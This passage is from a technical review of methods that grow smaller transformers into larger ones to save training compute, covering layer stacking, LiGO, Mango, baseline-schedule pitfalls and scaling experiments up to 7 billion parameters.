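For step 3, they multiply the number of training steps taken so far by a constant, which is 0.70 for doubling the depth and 0.55 for doubling the width. A model that doubles its depth after 10,000 steps therefore continues training as if it were a large model at step 7,000. Under Kaplan and colleagues' scaling law, neither the thresholds nor these constants depend on the model's size, so a developer can measure them on small models, including one trained from scratch, and reuse them on large ones.

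Training was unstable when Shen and colleagues restarted the learning-rate schedule or set the optimiser's averages to zero, as Gong and colleagues had done. This may help explain why function-preserving depth growth worked for Shen and colleagues after failing in the BERT experiments, though the models and the placement of the new layers also differed.

The savings shrank as training went on. These are the results for doubling the depth once, where the middle column is roughly the recommended stopping point:

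| Grown model | Stopped early | Recommended point | Trained longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Base, 125 million parameters | 24.7% | 20.4% | 19.8% |
| GPT-2 Large, about 760 million | 37.0% | 11.0% | 6.1% |

Doubling the depth twice raised the saving for GPT-2 Large at the recommended point to 14.5%. From that point on, only the smaller model shows savings near the headline figure of 22%.

Shen and colleagues also calculated how much compute a perfect growth operator could save, if growing the model harmed neither the loss nor the rate at which it improves. Compared with training a single model of the best size for its budget, one growth step would save 17% of total compute and two would save 21%. With more steps, the saving levels off at about 24%. The 37% in the table exceeds this ceiling because its baseline was GPT-2 Large trained for only 5,000 steps, and a smaller model would have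 reached the same loss with less compute. The calculation also relies on Kaplan and colleagues' scaling law, which Hoffmann and colleagues revised in the same month, so the exact percentages are less certain than the diminishing returns from extra steps.

### How an unfinished schedule can look like a speed-up

All of these figures depend on how well the baseline could have done in less time. In *Scaling Law with Learning Rate Annealing*, Tissue, Wang and Wang (2024) describe the loss during a run with two main terms. One falls as training accumulates, and the other lowers the loss further as the learning rate decreases.

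An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose the learning rate falls in a straight line from its peak to zero, and the loss after t hours is

loss = 2.61 + 9/t + 0.4 × r

where r is the current learning rate as a fraction of its peak. A researcher trains a baseline with a schedule of 100 hours. The researcher then trains the same network in the same way with a schedule of 75 hours, and calls this a new method.

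| Hours of training | Baseline, 100-hour schedule | "New method", 75-hour schedule |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.99 | 2.92 |
| 75 | 2.83 | 2.73 (finished) |
| 94 | 2.73 | |
| 100 | 2.70 (finished) | |

The baseline takes 94 hours to reach the loss that the "new method" reaches in 75, an apparent speed-up of 25%. The two runs differ only in when the learning rate reaches zero.

Suppose a method does help a little and finishes at a loss of 2.72 after 75 hours. Ordinary training with a schedule of the right length would need 82 hours to finish at 2.72, so the true speed-up is 9%. The 100-hour baseline passes 2.72 at 96 hours, so a comparison with its loss curve gives 28%. If the researcher instead treats 2.72 as close enough to the baseline's final loss of 2.70 and compares against the full 100 hours, the figure becomes 33%.

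Gong and colleagues' result is most like that last comparison. Both of their models finished 400,000 steps, with similar losses. By Kaddour and colleagues' argument, the comparison lacks a baseline whose schedule ends when the stacked model's does, at 338 hours. The baseline would have completed about 307,000 steps by then. Loss changes slowly by that stage, so this shorter baseline might have finished almost as well. If it would have been clearly worse, the saving was real. This problem affects Shen and colleagues' comparison less, because their grown model joins the baseline's schedule and should reach a given loss at about the same point on it.

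The effect is well established. Hoffmann and colleagues found that a model ends up worse when its cosine schedule is much longer than the training run. *The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling* (2025) supports this with a theoretical upper bound on the error, which is lowest when a cosine schedule ends exactly when training does.

### The re-test

Kaddour and colleagues presented their comparison at NeurIPS in 2023. They tested layer stacking and five other methods whose inventors had claimed faster training. Of the five, one skips random layers, two choose which examples to train on, and two are the optimisers Lion and Sophia.

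Kaddour and colleagues gave every method the same amount of training time, which they calculated by multiplying the number of steps by the average time per step on a reference machine. They used the reference machine's timing wherever the training took place, because clock time varies between machines. They rejected the number of steps alone as a measure because steps differ in how much computation they need, and the number of operations because it ignores delays such as memory access. The reference machine had one Nvidia RTX 3090 processor for BERT and one A100 for T5, a language model that reads its input with one set of layers and writes its output with another.

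The BERT had 16 layers and 120 million parameters, and the T5 was the standard Base size. Kaddour and colleagues trained both on web text, without repeating any of it, for budgets of 6, 12 and 24 hours. They tied the learning rate to elapsed time so that every schedule ended with its budget. They also tuned the settings specific to each method.

In the 24-hour runs, the stacked model doubled its depth at 3 hours and again at 7.2 hours, matching Gong and colleagues' proportions. BERT grew from 4 layers to 8, then to 16. If the time per step were proportional to depth, the stacked run would complete about 55% more steps than the baseline. The re-test measured whether more steps, most of them on a shallower network, trained the model better than fewer steps at full depth.

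By training loss, stacking was the only method to beat the baseline consistently across models and budgets. But its lead shrank as the budget grew and had almost disappeared with a 24-hour budget.

The scores on language tasks were less clear. SuperGLUE is a harder successor to GLUE, and SNI (Super-Natural-Instructions) measures how well a model's answers to written instructions match reference answers. Each figure is an average over three runs, followed by its standard deviation.

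| Test | Model | 6 hours | 12 hours | 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE (BERT) | Baseline | 77.1 ± 0.2 | 77.8 ± 0.2 | 78.3 ± 1.1 |
| | Stacking | 76.8 ± 0.8 | 78.4 ± 0.4 | 79.4 ± 0.2 |
| SuperGLUE (BERT) | Baseline | 57.8 ± 0.9 | 58.5 ± 1.1 | 58.6 ± 1.2 |
| | Stacking | 58.6 ± 1.0 | 57.9 ± 0.7 | 58.7 ± 2.0 |
| SNI (T5) | Baseline | 34.2 ± 0.2 | 38.3 ± 0.4 | 39.5 ± 0.1 |
| | Stacking | 38.9 ± 0.2 | 39.2 ± 0.1 | 38.9 ± 0.2 |

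Kaddour and colleagues conclude that none of the methods improved on the baseline's task performance at 24 hours. This is clearly true for T5. At 6 hours, stacking scored 38.9, which was far ahead of the baseline and already higher than the baseline's score at 12 hours, so it saved more than half the time on a short budget. But it then stopped improving, and by 24 hours the baseline had overtaken it by more than the spread between runs. The stacked T5 still had the lower training loss then, and Kaddour and colleagues do not explain why its score was worse.

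The GLUE results fit less well with the conclusion that stacking's gain vanishes with longer training. Stacking was 0.3 points behind the baseline at 6 hours and 1.1 points ahead at 24. But the baseline's 24-hour runs varied so much that this lead could be chance, and stacking had no lead on SuperGLUE. Stacking's advantage on BERT seems to have been small at every budget, and three runs per method were too few to establish whether it was zero.

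### What the re-test left open

Every budget was a day or less on a single processor. Kaddour and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not carry over to much longer training. They note, however, that their models came within a few points of the published originals, with BERT scoring about 79 against 80.9 on GLUE and T5 scoring 39.5 against 41.0 on SNI. They also argue that a method for efficient training should work when resources are limited.

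A more serious limit is that the models stayed the same size while the budgets grew. A developer with four times as much compute would normally train a larger model. Shen and colleagues' savings also shrank with longer training at a fixed size, so the benefit may depend on how long the training is relative to the model's size. If so, the narrowing gap at 24 hours is weak evidence about a much larger model trained on a much larger budget. *Stacking Your Transformers* later tested stacking on models of up to 7 billion parameters.

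The re-test also covered only one growth operator. Kaddour and colleagues did not run staged training, bert2BERT or LiGO, which learns a linear map from the small model's weights to the large model's. Their results weaken the original evidence for stacking BERT, but they do not measure the savings from growth methods in general.

Their way of comparing methods has held up better than any single score. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) applied similar rules to AdamW and ten other optimisers in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*. Earlier papers had claimed that new optimisers were 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. With careful tuning and comparisons at the end of training, none was more than 1.4 times as fast, and the best was only about 1.1 times as fast on models with 1.2 billion parameters. Some loss curves crossed more than once while the learning rate was falling, so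 the ranking mid-run could differ from the final one.

Wen and colleagues doubled AdamW's training speed in a widely copied recipe for a small GPT model just by choosing a better learning rate. Growth experiments can therefore overstate the new method's advantage, even when both models get complete schedules, if its developers tuned the grown model but left the baseline on settings copied from earlier work.

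Some papers now include the warning about schedules with their own results. *ZEMA* (2026), an optimiser paper from November, notes that its losses after 0.4 billion tokens come from a 3.2-billion-token schedule, and that a run designed to end at 0.4 billion would have given different values.

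## LiGO, a learned linear map from small weights to large

The operators described so far follow rules that researchers wrote in advance, such as copying a unit and halving its outgoing weights. Wang and colleagues instead used gradient descent to find the rule. Their linear growth operator, LiGO, writes all the weights of the base model as one long list and multiplies the list by a matrix M:

Θ(large) = M Θ(small)

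Each weight in the large model is a weighted sum of the small model's weights, and the linear map M holds the coefficients. A developer trains M for about 100 steps to lower the large model's training loss, uses M once to build the large model, and then trains all of that model's weights as usual.

### Why M needs structure

If each layer has a single square weight matrix, a base model with 6 layers of width 512 has 6 × 512², or about 1.6 million, weights, and a grown model with 12 layers of width 768 has 12 × 768², or about 7.1 million. M needs one entry for every pair of an old and a new weight, or about 1.1 × 10¹³ entries. At two bytes per number, M would take up about 22 terabytes and the grown model about 14 megabytes.

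Wang and colleagues shrink M in two steps. They first separate width from depth, so that M widens each old layer separately and then combines the widened layers into new ones. This still leaves about 9.3 × 10¹¹ entries, because widening a layer needs an entry for every pair of its 262,144 old weights and 589,824 new ones.

The second step restricts how a layer can widen. Two matrices, A and B, each with 768 rows and 512 columns, turn the old weight matrix W into

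W(wide) = B W Aᵀ

where ᵀ means that rows and columns swap places. Each row of W holds the incoming weights of one output unit. B therefore makes new output units by combining old ones, and A does the same for the inputs.

If vec(W) stands for the entries of W written as a single column, the same operation is

vec(B W Aᵀ) = (A ⊗ B) vec(W)

The symbol ⊗ denotes the Kronecker product, which multiplies B by each entry of A and arranges the results in a grid. When a 2 × 2 matrix grows to 3 × 3, an unrestricted linear map has 9 × 4 = 36 free entries. The Kronecker product also has 36 entries, but the 6 numbers in A and the 6 in B determine them all.

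For depth, each new layer i is a weighted sum of the widened old layers:

W(new, i) = w(i,1) B₁W₁A₁ᵀ + … + w(i,6) B₆W₆A₆ᵀ

A single number w(i,j) sets how much of old layer j goes into new layer i, so the depth step from 6 layers to 12 uses 12 × 6 = 72 numbers.

| Form of the map | Entries to learn |
|---|---|
| Unrestricted M | 1.1 × 10¹³ |
| Width and depth separated | 9.3 × 10¹¹ |
| Kronecker factors and 72 blending weights | 4.7 million |

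### Stacking, interposition and Net2Net as special cases

Wang and colleagues prove that several older operators are particular choices of A, B and w. For depth growth alone, A and B are identity matrices, which leave each layer unchanged, and w picks the layers. Growing from three layers to six looks like this:

| New layer | Blending weights for stacking | Blending weights for interposition |
|---|---|---|
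| 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 2 | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 3 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 4 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 5 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1 |
| 6 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |

LiGO can also use fractions, such as a new layer that is 70% old layer 2 and 30% old layer 3.

LiGO can reproduce the weights from the earlier Net2Net example, in which a network with two hidden units grew to three by copying h₂. The first layer needs a B with rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 1), which repeats h₂'s incoming weights (2, −0.5). The second layer needs an A with rows (1, 0), (0, ½) and (0, ½), which turns the outgoing weights (2, 4) into (2, 2, 2).

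### Matching the maps across a transformer

A transformer layer has several weight matrices, and the maps that enlarge them must be consistent with each other. The residual connection adds a layer's correction to its input position by position, so position 600 must represent the same thing in both. Wang and colleagues ensure this by using one map, B(emb), wherever a matrix reads from or writes to the list of numbers passed between layers. B(emb) also widens the embedding table, which turns tokens into numbers.

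Inside the attention step, three matrices compute a query, a key and a value for every token. The match between one token's query and another's key decides how much of the other's value to mix in, and a fourth matrix converts the mixture back into a correction. The feed-forward step has two matrices. The maps fit together as follows:

| Weight matrix | Input map (A) | Output map (B) |
|---|---|---|
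| Embedding | none | B(emb) |
| Query, key, value | B(emb) | B(Q), B(K), B(V) |
| Attention output | B(V) | B(emb) |
| First feed-forward | B(emb) | B(ff) |
| Second feed-forward | B(ff) | B(emb) |
| Final output layer | B(emb) | none |

Each type of matrix has its own weights for blending the old layers, so a new layer's query matrix can come mostly from one old layer and its feed-forward matrices from another.

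Because of this tying, the transformer version of LiGO cannot reproduce Net2Net's weights exactly. When Net2Net duplicates a unit, it keeps the incoming weights and halves the outgoing ones, whereas the tied maps must scale both by the same factor. With ReLU units, LiGO can still produce the same outputs by scaling both by 1/√2, since the two factors multiply to ½.

In the paper's algorithm as written, every layer also uses the same width maps. For growing BERT from width 512 to 768, these maps have about 7.9 million entries, most of them in B(ff). Because the maps are shared, the blended matrix is B times a 512 × 512 matrix times Aᵀ, so at most 512 of its 768 singular values can be non-zero at the start. At least a third of the possible independent directions are then unused, compared with half after HyperCloning.

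### Learning the map

The base model's weights stay fixed while M is trained. Each step builds the large model from the current M, runs a batch through it and backpropagates the gradient to M. If G is the gradient of the loss with respect to a widened matrix B W Aᵀ, the gradient for B is G A Wᵀ. The gradient for a blending weight w(i,j) is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of new layer i's gradient and widened old layer j. The weight rises when adding more of that old layer would lower the loss.

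The command that Wang and colleagues published with their code selects a starting scheme named "stackbert_noisy", which suggests that the blending weights in M start as stacking with some noise, rather than being learned from scratch.

The learned step is not function-preserving. In an experiment with DeiT, a family of image transformers, the grown model classified 72% of ImageNet pictures correctly after the 100 steps, while the base model, DeiT-S, normally reaches about 80%.

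Learning M for longer hardly helped. A grown BERT-Base needed 215,000 further steps to reach its target loss when M was learned for 100 to 1,000 steps, and 214,000 when M was learned for 10,000. The extra compute used to learn M cut the compute saving from 44.7% to 38.9%.

One likely reason is that M minimises the loss right after growth, which is a poor guide to later loss. *Landscape-Aware Growing* (2024) tested 30 ways to grow a 12-layer model to 16 layers and found little correlation between the loss immediately after growth and the loss 100,000 steps later. This suggests that a learned operator can minimise the initial loss and still give the large model no better a start than a simpler operator.

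### The savings, with and without the base model

LiGO reduced the training computation for BERT-Base by 44.7%, and the clock time by 40.7%, when growing it from a BERT-Small with 6 layers of width 512. The computation saved was 47.2% for RoBERTa, which is BERT trained with larger batches and a higher learning rate. For BERT-Large, it was 45.2% when grown from BERT-Base but only 30.3% from BERT-Small, so starting from a model closer in size helped. Among models that predict the next token, growing GPT2-Medium (345 million parameters) from GPT2-Base (117 million) saved 22.5%. The largest saving was 55.4%, for DeiT-B grown from DeiT-S, which is half as wide.

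These figures include the compute for learning M but not for training the small model. For BERT, the paper gives enough detail to estimate that missing compute. Wang and colleagues trained BERT-Small for 220,000 steps. By the parameter formula, each step takes 22% as much compute as a BERT-Base step, so training BERT-Small took the equivalent of 49,000 BERT-Base steps, or 12% of the baseline's 400,000. With this included, the saving in total compute is about 32%.

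That estimate leaves out the final layer, which scores every word in the vocabulary and takes up a larger share of a small model's compute than of a large one's. Including it reduces the saving to about 27%.

Wang and colleagues also grew a BERT-Small that had trained for only 50,000 steps. The saving in extra compute fell to 35.2%, but the base model took so much less compute to train that the total saving was still 31% or 32%. A developer who trains a small model only to grow it can therefore stop early without reducing the total saving. MIT News likewise reported that LiGO sped up training even without an existing pretrained model.

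| Grown model | Saving in extra compute | Estimated saving in total compute |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base, base trained for 220,000 steps | 44.7% | 27–32% |
| BERT-Base, base trained for 50,000 steps | 35.2% | 31–32% |
| DeiT-B | 55.4% | about 30% |
| GPT2-Medium | 22.5% | unclear, possibly none |

The DeiT estimate assumes that DeiT-S trained for 300 passes through the data, like the other image models in the paper. For GPT2-Medium, the paper doesn't give the length of the base model's training. Each GPT2-Base step takes 28% as much compute as a GPT2-Medium step, so the saving disappears if the base model trained for more than about 80% as many steps as the baseline.

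The learning-rate schedule is less of a worry here than in the earlier BERT experiments. The grown DeiT-B trained for the full 300 passes and finished at 81.7% accuracy, against 81.1% for the baseline, so it exceeded the baseline's final score before its own schedule ended. Any effect of the schedule would therefore have made LiGO's saving look smaller. The same holds for BERT if the grown model also followed the 400,000-step schedule, as the paper's description implies.

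Wang and colleagues tested LiGO on one model with more than a billion parameters, a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT2 grown from GPT2-Medium. It reached a given loss with 39% less compute, but the run lasted only 15,000 steps, so it is weak evidence about a fully trained model.

### Mango and other learned operators

LiGO builds a new query matrix only from old query matrices. In *Reusing Pretrained Models by Multi-linear Operators for Efficient Training*, Pan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) let every new weight depend on every old one. They had noticed that attention patterns are similar across layers, within layers and even between models of different sizes.

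Their operator, Mango, cuts each layer into 12 square blocks, four from the attention step and eight from the feed-forward step. An unrestricted map between all the blocks of a 6-layer model of width 512 and a 12-layer model of width 768 would have 1.6 × 10¹⁵ entries. Mango replaces it with four small arrays, which handle the type of block, the layer, the input width and the output width. A setting called the rank controls how richly the four interact. At rank 1, the formula for each new block reduces to

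new block = B (weighted sum of all old blocks in all layers) Aᵀ

where A and B are the same everywhere. In this example, that takes about 790,000 entries, roughly a tenth of LiGO's number. Mango is thus more general than LiGO in which weights it can combine, but at rank 1 it has less freedom in how it widens them.

Pan and colleagues also trained Mango for 100 steps. When they raised the rank from 1 to 10, the model's accuracy right after growth rose by 1.19 percentage points in one case, but later training was no faster. This is another sign that the learning objective doesn't capture how quickly the grown model will train. They used rank 1 for their main experiments, which compared Mango with LiGO and the hand-made bert2BERT. The savings below exclude the base model.

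| Grown model | bert2BERT | LiGO | Mango |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-B | 64.4% | 55.7% | 76.4% |
| BERT-Base | 35.6% | 33.5% | 39.2% |
| GPT-Base | about 43% | 38.1% | 59.9% |

The saving on DeiT would still be about 51% after adding the compute for a full training run of DeiT-S. For BERT and GPT, the base model was the main size used in the bert2BERT paper, which uses 44% as much compute per pass as the large model. If the base models trained for as many passes as the baselines, Mango would save about 15% of total compute on GPT but use slightly more compute than training from scratch on BERT.

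*LESA* (2025) also learns how to grow a model, but it uses a small neural network instead of LiGO's linear map. The network learns from every run of three consecutive layers in Llama 3 8B, which gives only 30 examples, and then generates new layers to insert between adjacent ones. Adding 16 of these layers extends the model from 32 layers to 48 and brings it to 11.5 billion parameters. *CLIP-Map* (2026) applies structured maps like LiGO's in reverse, to compress a large model into a small one.

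### Learned maps against plain copying

In Wang and colleagues' own tests, the learned map saved more training compute than the fixed growth rules they compared it with. When only BERT's width grew, LiGO saved 41.6%, more than direct copying, Net2Net-style widening or bert2BERT's method of borrowing weights from the layer above. When only its depth grew, LiGO saved 51.7%, more than stacking or interposition. When both grew, it saved 44.7%, compared with 34.1% for progressive stacking and 29.0% for bert2BERT.

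But the 34.1% saving for progressive stacking already accounts for training the small models. LiGO's comparable saving is the 27% to 32% estimated above, which is level with stacking or slightly behind. On DeiT-B, LiGO's 30% is better than stacking's 23.8%, but a later variant of stacking that trains the layers in stages saved 36.7%.

The comparison with bert2BERT is also unsettled, because the two papers report conflicting results. On DeiT-B, Wang and colleagues report 55.4% for LiGO and 40.8% for bert2BERT. Pan and colleagues report almost the same figure for LiGO, 55.7%, but 64.4% for bert2BERT. In their experiments, bert2BERT's hand-made operator beat LiGO on all three models. The 24-point difference between the two bert2BERT results is larger than most of the gaps between methods, so the implementation or tuning of each competing method probably matters more than whether its map is learned.

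*A Multi-Level Framework for Accelerating Training Transformer Models* (Zou, Zhang and Deng, 2024) included the base model in the comparison. Both methods' savings were much smaller than the headline figures.

| Grown model | Stacking, compute | LiGO, compute | Stacking, clock time | LiGO, clock time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 15.2% | 17.4% | 8.2% | 7.9% |
| GPT-Base | 9.5% | 14.1% | 8.4% | 6.9% |
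| DeiT-B | 23.8% | 25.4% | 15.1% | 12.0% |

LiGO saved slightly more compute and slightly less time in each case. The DeiT-B figures are probably not an independent test. The stacking figures are identical to Wang and colleagues', and LiGO's savings are exactly 30 and 40 points below the originals, as if Zou and colleagues had subtracted a fixed amount for the base model. Zou and colleagues were also promoting their own method, which outperformed both. Still, their BERT result agrees with the estimate from Wang and colleagues' data that LiGO and stacking are close once all the compute is counted.

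Other comparisons are mixed. *Stacking Your Transformers* found that a learned operator did about as well as stacking when adding depth, but worse than simpler operators when adding width. In *A Comparative Survey*, Pandey, Ghebremichael and colleagues grew tiny models from 4 layers to 8. LiGO worked best on Wikipedia text, but stacking and interposition did better on a small collection of Shakespeare. When the Shakespeare model also grew in width, training from scratch beat every growth method. LiGO may have done badly on the smallest dataset because M must also be learned from data.

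Learning M has therefore not been shown to beat plain copying on total compute, and copying is simpler. Recent studies of growth have mostly returned to hand-designed operators. Mallik and colleagues did not test learned maps because the extra training stage makes it harder to tell how much of a gain comes from the starting weights. *Preservation Is Not Enough for Width Growth* (2026) treats LiGO as the main earlier work on learned growth, but studies how to choose among ready-made wide models after a little training.

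LiGO may also work less well when applied repeatedly. Zou and colleagues used it to grow two GPT-Large models, one directly from GPT-Base and the other from a GPT-Base that LiGO had grown from a smaller model. The two GPT-Base models performed about equally well before the last step, but the twice-grown GPT-Large improved significantly more slowly. Zou and colleagues attribute this to unused directions in the weight matrices, a problem they expect to worsen with each growth step. They tested this on only one pair of models, but it could matter to a developer who grows each new model from the last and so repeats the step many times.

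## Stacking tested on language models of up to 7 billion parameters

Kaddour and colleagues' re-test left open whether stacking helps with larger models and longer runs. In *Stacking Your Transformers*, Wenyu Du, Tongxu Luo and colleagues tested stacking on models with up to 7 billion parameters. They also trained one small model on 750 billion tokens, partly to find out whether the gain disappears with more data. Finally, they compared copying with a learned map under the same conditions.

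### Four operators at equal total compute

Du and colleagues trained a model with 400 million parameters on 10 billion tokens, grew it to 1.1 billion in a single step, and trained the result on another 97.5 billion tokens. The from-scratch baseline trained on 100 billion. Without the embedding tables, the base model was about a quarter of the final size, so both procedures used the same total compute. The team tried four operators, each in depth and in width:

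- **Copy.** In depth, it stacks the whole sequence of layers. In width, it splits units unevenly, much as LEMON does.
- **Learned map.** This is the team's own version of LiGO.
- **Zeros.** In depth, it copies layers but sets their last matrices to zero, so that their corrections start at zero. In width, it gives new units random incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero.
- **Random.** It fills the new parts with random weights and hides their output behind a mask, which it removes gradually during training.

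The table gives each operator's speed-up and the change in total compute needed to match the baseline's loss.

| Operator | Depth: speed-up | Depth: compute | Width: speed-up | Width: compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 49.1% | 33% less | −0.7% | 1% more |
| Learned map | 48.6% | 33% less | −15.4% | 18% more |
| Zeros | 46.6% | 32% less | −17.9% | 22% more |
| Random | −25.7% | 35% more | −13.8% | 16% more |

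Du and colleagues call stacking the clear winner. It had the best average accuracy on the language tests, at 52.8% against 51.5% for the learned map and 50.1% for the baseline. But its final loss was only slightly lower than the learned map's (2.151 against 2.156), and the team did not have the resources to repeat the runs and measure the effect of chance. The gap between growing depth and growing width is much larger and more convincing.

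Adding random layers may have worked poorly because its inventors designed the method for many small growth steps, as Du and colleagues point out. The width results don't rule out width growth either, since SPARKLING later reduced total compute by growing a model's width.

### Larger models and longer runs

Du and colleagues then stacked larger models. Each base model had a quarter of the final number of layers and trained on 10 billion tokens, as before. The second column in the table is the point in the baseline's training at which they compared the two models.

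| Final size | Baseline's tokens | Tokens per parameter | Speed-up | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 240 billion | 80 | 54.5% | 35% |
| 7 billion | 300 billion | 43 | 54.6% | 35% |
| 410 million | 400 billion | 980 | 53.1% | 35% |
| 410 million | 700 billion | 1,700 | 31.0% | 24% |

The stacked model with 7 billion parameters reached the baseline's loss with compute equivalent to training on 194 billion tokens. Its base model accounted for only 2.5 billion of those, so the savings are almost the same whether or not the base model's compute is counted. Stacking also sped up the training of Samba, an architecture that uses attention in only some of its layers, by about 60%.

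The savings did not shrink as the models got larger. In the longest training run, which used the smallest model, the speed-up fell from 53.1% at 400 billion tokens to 31.0% at 700 billion, although the number of tokens saved grew from about 139 billion to 166 billion. Du and colleagues fitted a curve to the difference in loss and predict that stacking would still help after 8 trillion tokens. That is more than ten times as many as they trained on, so the prediction is uncertain.

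The savings are too large to come only from doing the early steps on a small model. A large model normally learns at least as much per token as a small one, so the small base model, trained on 10 billion tokens, was at best as good as a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the same number. Training the base took as much compute as training the full-size model on 2.5 billion tokens, so the head start was worth at most 7.5 billion tokens. Yet the stacked model ended up 106 billion tokens ahead. If that measurement is right, the stacked model must also have improved faster after growth than a model trained from scratch would have from the same loss.

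### Unfinished learning-rate schedules

Du and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the measurement, which is that the learning rates never finished falling. They planned cosine schedules for a large number of tokens but stopped training when more urgent jobs needed the processors. Because both models stopped early, the comparison avoids the usual problem of giving only the new method a complete schedule. But the gap between the models might have changed once the learning rates had fully decayed, and the loss falls so slowly late in training that a small difference in loss translates into a large difference in tokens.

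The baseline's settings may also have favoured stacking, since *Stacking Your Transformers* lists only one peak learning rate for each model size. But the baseline was not obviously weak. After 100 billion tokens of training, the 1.1-billion-parameter baseline averaged 50.1% on seven language tests, and Pythia-1B, an openly released model of similar size, averaged 50.5%.

### When to grow, and by how much

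To find the best time to grow, Du and colleagues trained base models on 0, 1, 5, 10, 20 or 50 billion tokens and made each four times as deep. They did this for final sizes of 410 million, 1.1 billion and 3 billion parameters. For each amount of total compute, they fitted a parabola to the losses and took its lowest point. They then fitted a rule to those points:

log₁₀(d) = 0.88 × log₁₀(N) + 163.27 / log₁₀(C) − 5.74

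Here d is the number of tokens for the base model, N is the number of parameters in the grown model, and C is the total compute in operations.

Take a model with 7 billion parameters and a budget of 1.26 × 10²² operations, enough to train it from scratch on 300 billion tokens. The logarithms of N and C are 9.845 and 22.10, so

log₁₀(d) = 8.66 + 7.39 − 5.74 = 10.31

and d is about 20 billion tokens. Training the base model would take under 2% of the budget. Du and colleagues' own run of this size grew after 10 billion tokens, half the recommended number, because they had chosen the timing by hand.

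Under the rule, models trained with more compute should be grown earlier. Llama 2 7B, which trained on 2 trillion tokens, would be grown after 11 billion, and Llama 3 8B, which trained on 15 trillion, after only 6.6 billion. For Llama 3 8B, training the base model would take about 0.01% of the total compute. Both cases are far outside the range of the runs Du and colleagues used to fit the rule, so these figures are rough guesses.

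The exact timing of stacking may not matter much, since a base model trained on only 1 billion tokens gave a significant speed-up. Stacking an untrained base model did no better than training from scratch, so the benefit depends on what the base model has learned.

Du and colleagues recommend a growth factor between 2 and 4. They tried factors from 2 to 24 for the 1.1-billion-parameter model and from 4 to 32 for the 3-billion-parameter model. A 2-layer base model repeated 16 times still beat the 3-billion-parameter baseline, but a 1-layer base model did worse than the baseline. Bu later had success with one-layer models, however. Du and colleagues had too little data for a reliable formula, so they suggest a factor of 4 in all cases.

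One growth step also worked better than two. Doubling a 6-layer model twice, as Gong and colleagues had done, gave an average accuracy 2.4 points lower after 100 billion tokens than growing it fourfold in a single step.

### Which layers to copy

Stacking beat interposition when Du and colleagues grew a model from 8 layers to 24. The two methods did equally well at first, but interposition fell behind as training continued. Du and colleagues explain this with a "connection rate", the share of neighbouring layers in the large model that were also neighbours in the small one. A 24-layer model has 23 pairs of neighbouring layers. With stacking, 21 of them (91%) were also neighbours in the 8-layer model, compared with only 7 (30%) with interposition.

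Which layers a developer copies evidently matters too, and the first few seem to be the wrong ones. Du and colleagues also grew a 6-layer model to 24 layers by repeating only some of its layers. Repeating layers 4 to 6 seven times worked about as well as stacking the whole model, while repeating layers 1 to 3 seven times was worse than training from scratch. Both versions have a connection rate of 74%, so the connection rate can't be the whole explanation.

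### Why the function need not survive

As Shen and colleagues had argued, an operator that raises the loss at first, like stacking, wastes compute until the model regains its old loss. But the wasted compute can be a tiny fraction of what a long training run uses.

The loss right after growth also predicts the final loss poorly. Across the 30 operators in *Landscape-Aware Growing*, the correlation between the two was −0.51, so operators with a lower initial loss tended to finish with a higher one. The loss after 5,000 steps had a correlation of 0.98 with the final loss. The operator with the lowest loss after 200 steps also finished best, while the one with the lowest initial loss finished about four-fifths of the way from the best to the worst. A developer could therefore try several operators for a few hundred steps each and keep the best.

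Du and colleagues tested this by mixing 20% random noise into copied weights. The noise slightly improved both width copying and stacking, but adding more made stacking much worse. They conclude that preserving the function and speeding up training are separate goals. Noise may have helped width copying for another reason, since it also makes copied units differ more from each other.

Their main comparison doesn't suggest that preserving the function is harmful. The zero operator preserves it when adding layers and was almost as fast as stacking. The masked random layers also preserve it but were the slowest. Gong and colleagues had found that layers whose corrections start at zero saved no time on BERT. The zero operator may have done better because it copies trained weights into most of each new layer and sets only the last matrices to zero.

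### Stacking as accelerated gradient descent

Agarwal, Awasthi and colleagues (2024), in *Stacking as Accelerated Gradient Descent*, offer a mathematical explanation for why copying layers speeds up training. They consider a network that gains one layer at a time, each starting as a copy of the layer below it. Let F(t) be the function the network computes with t layers. They treat the short training of each new layer as one step of gradient descent on the whole function:

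F(t + 1) = F(start) − step size × gradient of the loss at F(start)

F(start) is what the network computes just after it gains the layer. If the new layer's correction is zero, F(start) equals F(t), so adding layers amounts to ordinary gradient descent. If the new layer is random, the result is a noisy version of gradient descent. If it is a copy, it applies the previous layer's correction a second time, so that approximately

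F(start) ≈ F(t) + (F(t) − F(t − 1))

Stacking repeats the last change made to the network before the gradient corrects it. This closely resembles accelerated gradient descent, a method Yurii Nesterov published in 1983, which builds momentum by continuing in the direction of the previous step.

Suppose a network should learn to multiply its input by 2. Its first layer multiplies the input by 1.2, and its second layer adds 25% to the result, for a total of 1.5. A third layer that starts at zero leaves the total at 1.5. A copy of the second layer adds another 25%, which raises the total to 1.875 and leaves less to learn. Nesterov's method would repeat the last change of 0.3 and start from 1.8.

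The benefit of copying layers depends on the condition number κ, the ratio of the loss's largest curvature to its smallest. Agarwal and colleagues proved that the error remaining after adding T layers shrinks roughly as e^(−T/√κ) if the new layers are copied, and as e^(−T/κ) if they start at zero. If κ is 100, copying reaches the same error with roughly a tenth as many new layers.

The proof covers only networks without activation functions. It also assumes that the network starts near the best solution and that the developer scales each copy down slightly. In one of the paper's simulations, where the target was far from the starting point, the loss rose very sharply before it converged.

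This theory fits gradual stacking better than it fits the experiments by Du and colleagues, who added all the copies at once and then trained every layer for almost the whole run. It also predicts that copied layers should clearly beat layers that start at zero, but the measured speed-ups were 49.1% for copied layers and 46.6% for layers that start at zero. The theory may explain part of the gain but does not account for the lead of 106 billion tokens.

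### Better reasoning at a similar loss

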